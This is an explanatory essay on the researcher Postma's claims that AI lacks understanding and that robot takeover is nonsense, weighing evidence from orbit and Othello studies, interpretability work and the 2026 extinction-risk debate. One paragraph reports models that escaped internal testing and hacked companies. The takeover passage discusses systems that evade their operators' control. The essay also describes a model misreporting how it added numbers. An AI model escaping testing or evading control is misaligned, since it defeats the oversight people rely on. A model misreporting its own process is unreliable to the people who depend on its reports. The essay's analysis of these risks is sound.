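The clearest change is in Postma's subject, from networks that classify pictures and brightness records in 2020 to programs that write in 2023. His tone changed little, since "PR stunt" is as dismissive as "sheer nonsense". But in 2023 he was dismissing the novelty of a product, while admitting that parts of the technology were poorly understood and expecting it to affect every discipline. He had said neither in the 2020 interview.

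The move from "sheer nonsense" to a lecture with "Threats" as the first word of its title is too little evidence to conclude that Postma had become more concerned. Maastricht University published the title and the summary, and a general lecture on AI in 2024 was unlikely to leave threats out. He had also talked about one serious problem, bias, in 2020. The title shows that threats were a planned topic, but not how likely or serious he thought they were.

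Postma's view of his own role has hardly changed. In 2020 he wanted to paint "a more realistic picture" of what AI can do, and in 2023 he had a "sober message" for politicians. Both times he wanted people to combine technical knowledge with knowledge of human beings, and he was most interested in social uses of AI, in areas such as malnutrition and medical care.

People are most likely to quote Postma's claims about robots ruling the world and about understanding. In the 2023 interview, he neither repeated nor withdrew the first, and he did not say that ChatGPT lacks understanding. He may have said so in the lectures, which would be consistent with his earlier view. But anyone who quotes his 2020 sentence as a verdict on ChatGPT is applying it to a program that did not yet exist.

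## Whether AI lacks understanding, and what follows about risk

Whether Postma's 2020 remark about understanding holds for the language models of 2026 depends on what he meant by "understanding". People use the word in at least four senses.

People who say AI lacks understanding may mean that it lacks the ability to solve problems unlike its training examples, or a world model that supports predictions in new situations. They may mean that it lacks the knowledge of causes that people get by acting on things and watching what happens. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but anyone who pushes the needle down finds that this doesn't bring one. Or they may mean that AI lacks conscious experience, the feeling of grasping something.

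| Sense of understanding | Can performance test it? |
|---|---|
| Solving new problems | Yes, if the problems really are new |
| Having a world model | Partly: new tasks help, and so does looking inside the network |
| Knowing causes through acting | Partly: a test can show whether a system predicts the effects of an action, but not how it learned to |
| Conscious experience | No: researchers have no agreed test for it |

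Postma's phrase about how the planet fits together best matches a claim about world models and causes, and nothing in the interview suggests that he meant consciousness. The word "utterly" makes his claim easy to refute, because even a partial world model would be enough. It is harder to determine how much of a world model these systems have.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The experiment that best supports Postma is about planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns only to predict positions would also learn Newton's law.

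The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, with orbits shaped like those of known exoplanets. They turned the positions into a kind of text by sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a word. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. R² measures fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

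Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The masses within one system stay the same, so anybody who knows the law can work out all the forces from just one. In one of the simulated systems, the planet is 26.99 times as far from its sun as the Earth is from ours, and the force is 2.91 (the units don't matter here). When the distance shrinks to 25.62, the force must be 2.91 × (26.99 / 25.62)², or 3.23.

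Vafa and colleagues trained the finished network a little further, on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted the forces the network predicted. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One contained a mass but no distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same everywhere on its orbit. A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

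The network clearly did not use the right law of gravity, which is good evidence that excellent prediction does not guarantee a world model. The five formulas probably do not mean that it had stored five laws, because a search for a formula always returns something, and if the predictions are bad it will return something different each time. The result is weaker evidence that AI "utterly" lacks understanding, since Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of gravity, and few people would say that he understood nothing about planets.

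The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models of the time. They gave each model the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though such models learn from many texts about Newton's law. This is close to Postma's complaint, because the models had the law in words but failed to apply it when nobody named it. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the models are far behind those of late 2026.

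Results from the board game Othello are more mixed. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always made legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the same moves legal, so it had kept little more information about the board than it needed to predict legal moves. Yet learning to predict moves also helped with other tasks. A transformer trained this way first could later learn to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

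*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Stanford, attributes much of the orbit failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated words, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it had learned this only roughly. Without reliable positions, it could not work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead of bins and added noise during training so that small errors would not compound. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

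The number matters because Newton's mechanics needs only two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, with an acceleration of 1 towards the sun and a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue straight to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true orbit to three decimal places. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the pull to predict the next one well.

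| Positions available | Fit for Newton's forces (R²) | Fit for Kepler's ellipses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The figures measure how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the network's internal numbers. Given 100 positions, the network in effect fitted an ellipse and continued it. It predicted better than the network that computed forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accurate prediction can favour Kepler's solution over Newton's.

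This undermines any claim that such networks cannot represent Newton's forces. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so some of the understanding was theirs. Reading a force from the network's internal numbers is also weaker evidence than seeing the network use that force on a new task. Liu and colleagues themselves argue that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, which is close to Postma's distinction between finding patterns and understanding.

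### Evidence that models do more than match patterns

Orbit networks are small and specialised. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model from Anthropic. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas became active, then features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, the researchers replaced them with the features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, because the experiment changed the mechanism itself. If the model had only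 stored a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should have made no difference.

That is a small piece of a world model, containing cities, states and capitals that the model can recombine. The experiment contradicts "utterly" if Postma meant world models. But it is only one case, and knowing which state a city is in falls far short of knowing how a forest, a river and a village depend on one another.

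In another case study, a model added two-digit numbers, and when asked how it had reached its answer, it gave an explanation that did not match the process the researchers had traced. People also misdescribe how they think, so this does not show that the model cannot add, but it is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's reports about its own inner life. A model that learned from human writing would produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any, so those sentences are weak evidence about whether it has conscious experiences.

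The clearest evidence on new problems comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had produced with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude.

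The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several separate programs checked the reasoning. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

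No training data could have contained this proof, because nobody had one. Alpöge took part, so it is not a test of Claude working alone, but it would be very hard to describe the result as repeating familiar patterns. If understanding means solving problems unlike the training examples, Postma's sentence is no longer true of the best systems. The proof has much less bearing on the other senses of understanding. Lean checks whether each step follows, not how anybody found it, and the zeros of a function are not part of the physical world. The certifiers also said they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. They could be sure it was correct before mathematicians had understood it, so people can also establish correctness without understanding.

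A year earlier, the Dutch science writer Bennie Mols (2025) took a middle position in *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the parrot began to think"). He rejected the popular description of ChatGPT as a parrot that repeats language by chance. He pointed out that skills like arithmetic and programming had emerged from predicting words, and that models from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But he wrote that, at least for now, language models have hardly any understanding of the physical world, no internal model of how the world works and only a limited ability to think about causes.

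Mols was right to drop the parrot comparison. His claim of "no internal model" is too strong after the Texas experiment, unless he meant a single model of the whole world. His judgement that the models were creative in a small way, but no Einstein, is also already out of date. His doubts about whether the models understand causes and the physical world have held up better, and they are the closest to Postma's.

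Causes matter when a network controls a machine. In another 2025 article, Mols reported that when the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus and her colleagues examined the vision network of their self-driving car, they found that it used the entire image, including roadside bushes and trees, whereas human drivers mostly watch the horizon and the edges of the road. In the training data, bushes may coincide with certain steering movements without causing them, just as a washbasin can appear with a toothbrush. Rus's group is developing networks that can learn to connect causes with effects.

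Language models get most of their causal knowledge second-hand, from texts by people who did the experiments. That knowledge can still be correct, and most of what people know about volcanoes is second-hand too. Some models also act, in a narrow way, by writing programs and learning from the results of running them. But running a program is much quicker and tidier than replanting a forest, and a system that is good at one may be poor at the other.

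### From no understanding to no takeover

Postma called prophecies of ruling robots nonsense just before he said that AI lacks understanding. If he meant one as the reason for the other, the argument needs three premises:

1. AI systems do not understand how the world fits together.
2. They will still not understand it around 2050.
3. A system that does not understand this cannot take over the world.

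Postma made only the first claim. The second is a forecast and needs its own support. The Riemann proof came six years after the image networks of 2020, so a weakness of those networks may not last for thirty years.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what understanding means. If it means conscious experience, AI may well lack it, but then the third premise is implausible, since Deep Blue did not need conscious experience to beat Kasparov. If it means the ability to solve new problems, the third premise is reasonable, since taking over the world would be a new problem, but the first premise is now false. The argument is invalid if it uses one meaning in the first premise and the other in the third.

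The argument is strongest if understanding means knowledge of causes in the physical and social world. Ruling a planet would mean managing power stations, armies and harvests, and dealing with people who fight back, and current systems may be much weaker at this than at mathematics. But a system might need only enough of this knowledge for its purpose, as the Othello network needed only enough information about the board to make legal moves.

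An AI system needs less understanding to cause harm than to rule people. A virus can kill millions without understanding anything. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from 2026, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. The models could do this whether or not they understood anything as a person would. Poor understanding can even add to the danger, because a capable system that misjudges the effects of its actions will cause more accidents.

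Postma has a good reply to part of this. He was rejecting the specific idea that robots will rule the world, and in the same interview he asked for independent checks on existing systems. Someone can consistently dismiss film-style robots as nonsense and worry that talk of them distracts politicians from the problem of biased software.

The reply does not adequately defend the forecast, though. Postma spoke about the next thirty years, so he cannot limit his claim to the systems of 2020. And the checks he wanted were meant to catch errors such as the missed toothbrushes. Measuring a system's accuracy for rich and poor homes would not show whether it might evade its operators' control.

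### How far apart the experts are

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger thinks Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was talking about future systems and thinks the current risks are low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

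Hubinger spoke of everyone dying by about 2036 and Postma of robots ruling by about 2050, which are somewhat different forecasts. Still, it is hard to see how the first could be a serious possibility and the second sheer nonsense. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). Hubinger did not make that calculation, and the risk could just as well rise or fall.

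Others share his concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His change of mind carries some weight because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

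But expertise in neural networks does not make someone a good forecaster. In 2016 Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In 2024 Mols found a shortage of radiologists and blamed the mistake on Hinton's lack of medical knowledge. That mistake is a reason to be cautious about both Hinton's percentages and Postma's forecast.

Other people in the field think the extinction estimates are too high or shouldn't be made at all. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert counts even moderate probabilities of mass extinction among "the most extreme views of risk" (Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*). He thinks these views spread because fear is a simple story. That explains why the public heard about them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure,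 makes a more precise objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, so a figure like 10% suggests expertise that does not exist.

Gold is right that readers may mistake a personal estimate for a measurement. But his objection applies equally to people who are sure that nothing will happen. Postma's "sheer nonsense" is also an estimate, of roughly 0%, and he had no better record to base it on.

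Waiting will not settle the matter either. If humanity still exists in 2036, someone who put the risk of extinction by then at 0% will have given that outcome a probability of 1, and someone who said 10% will have given it 0.9. Survival would favour the first forecast by a factor of only about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence.
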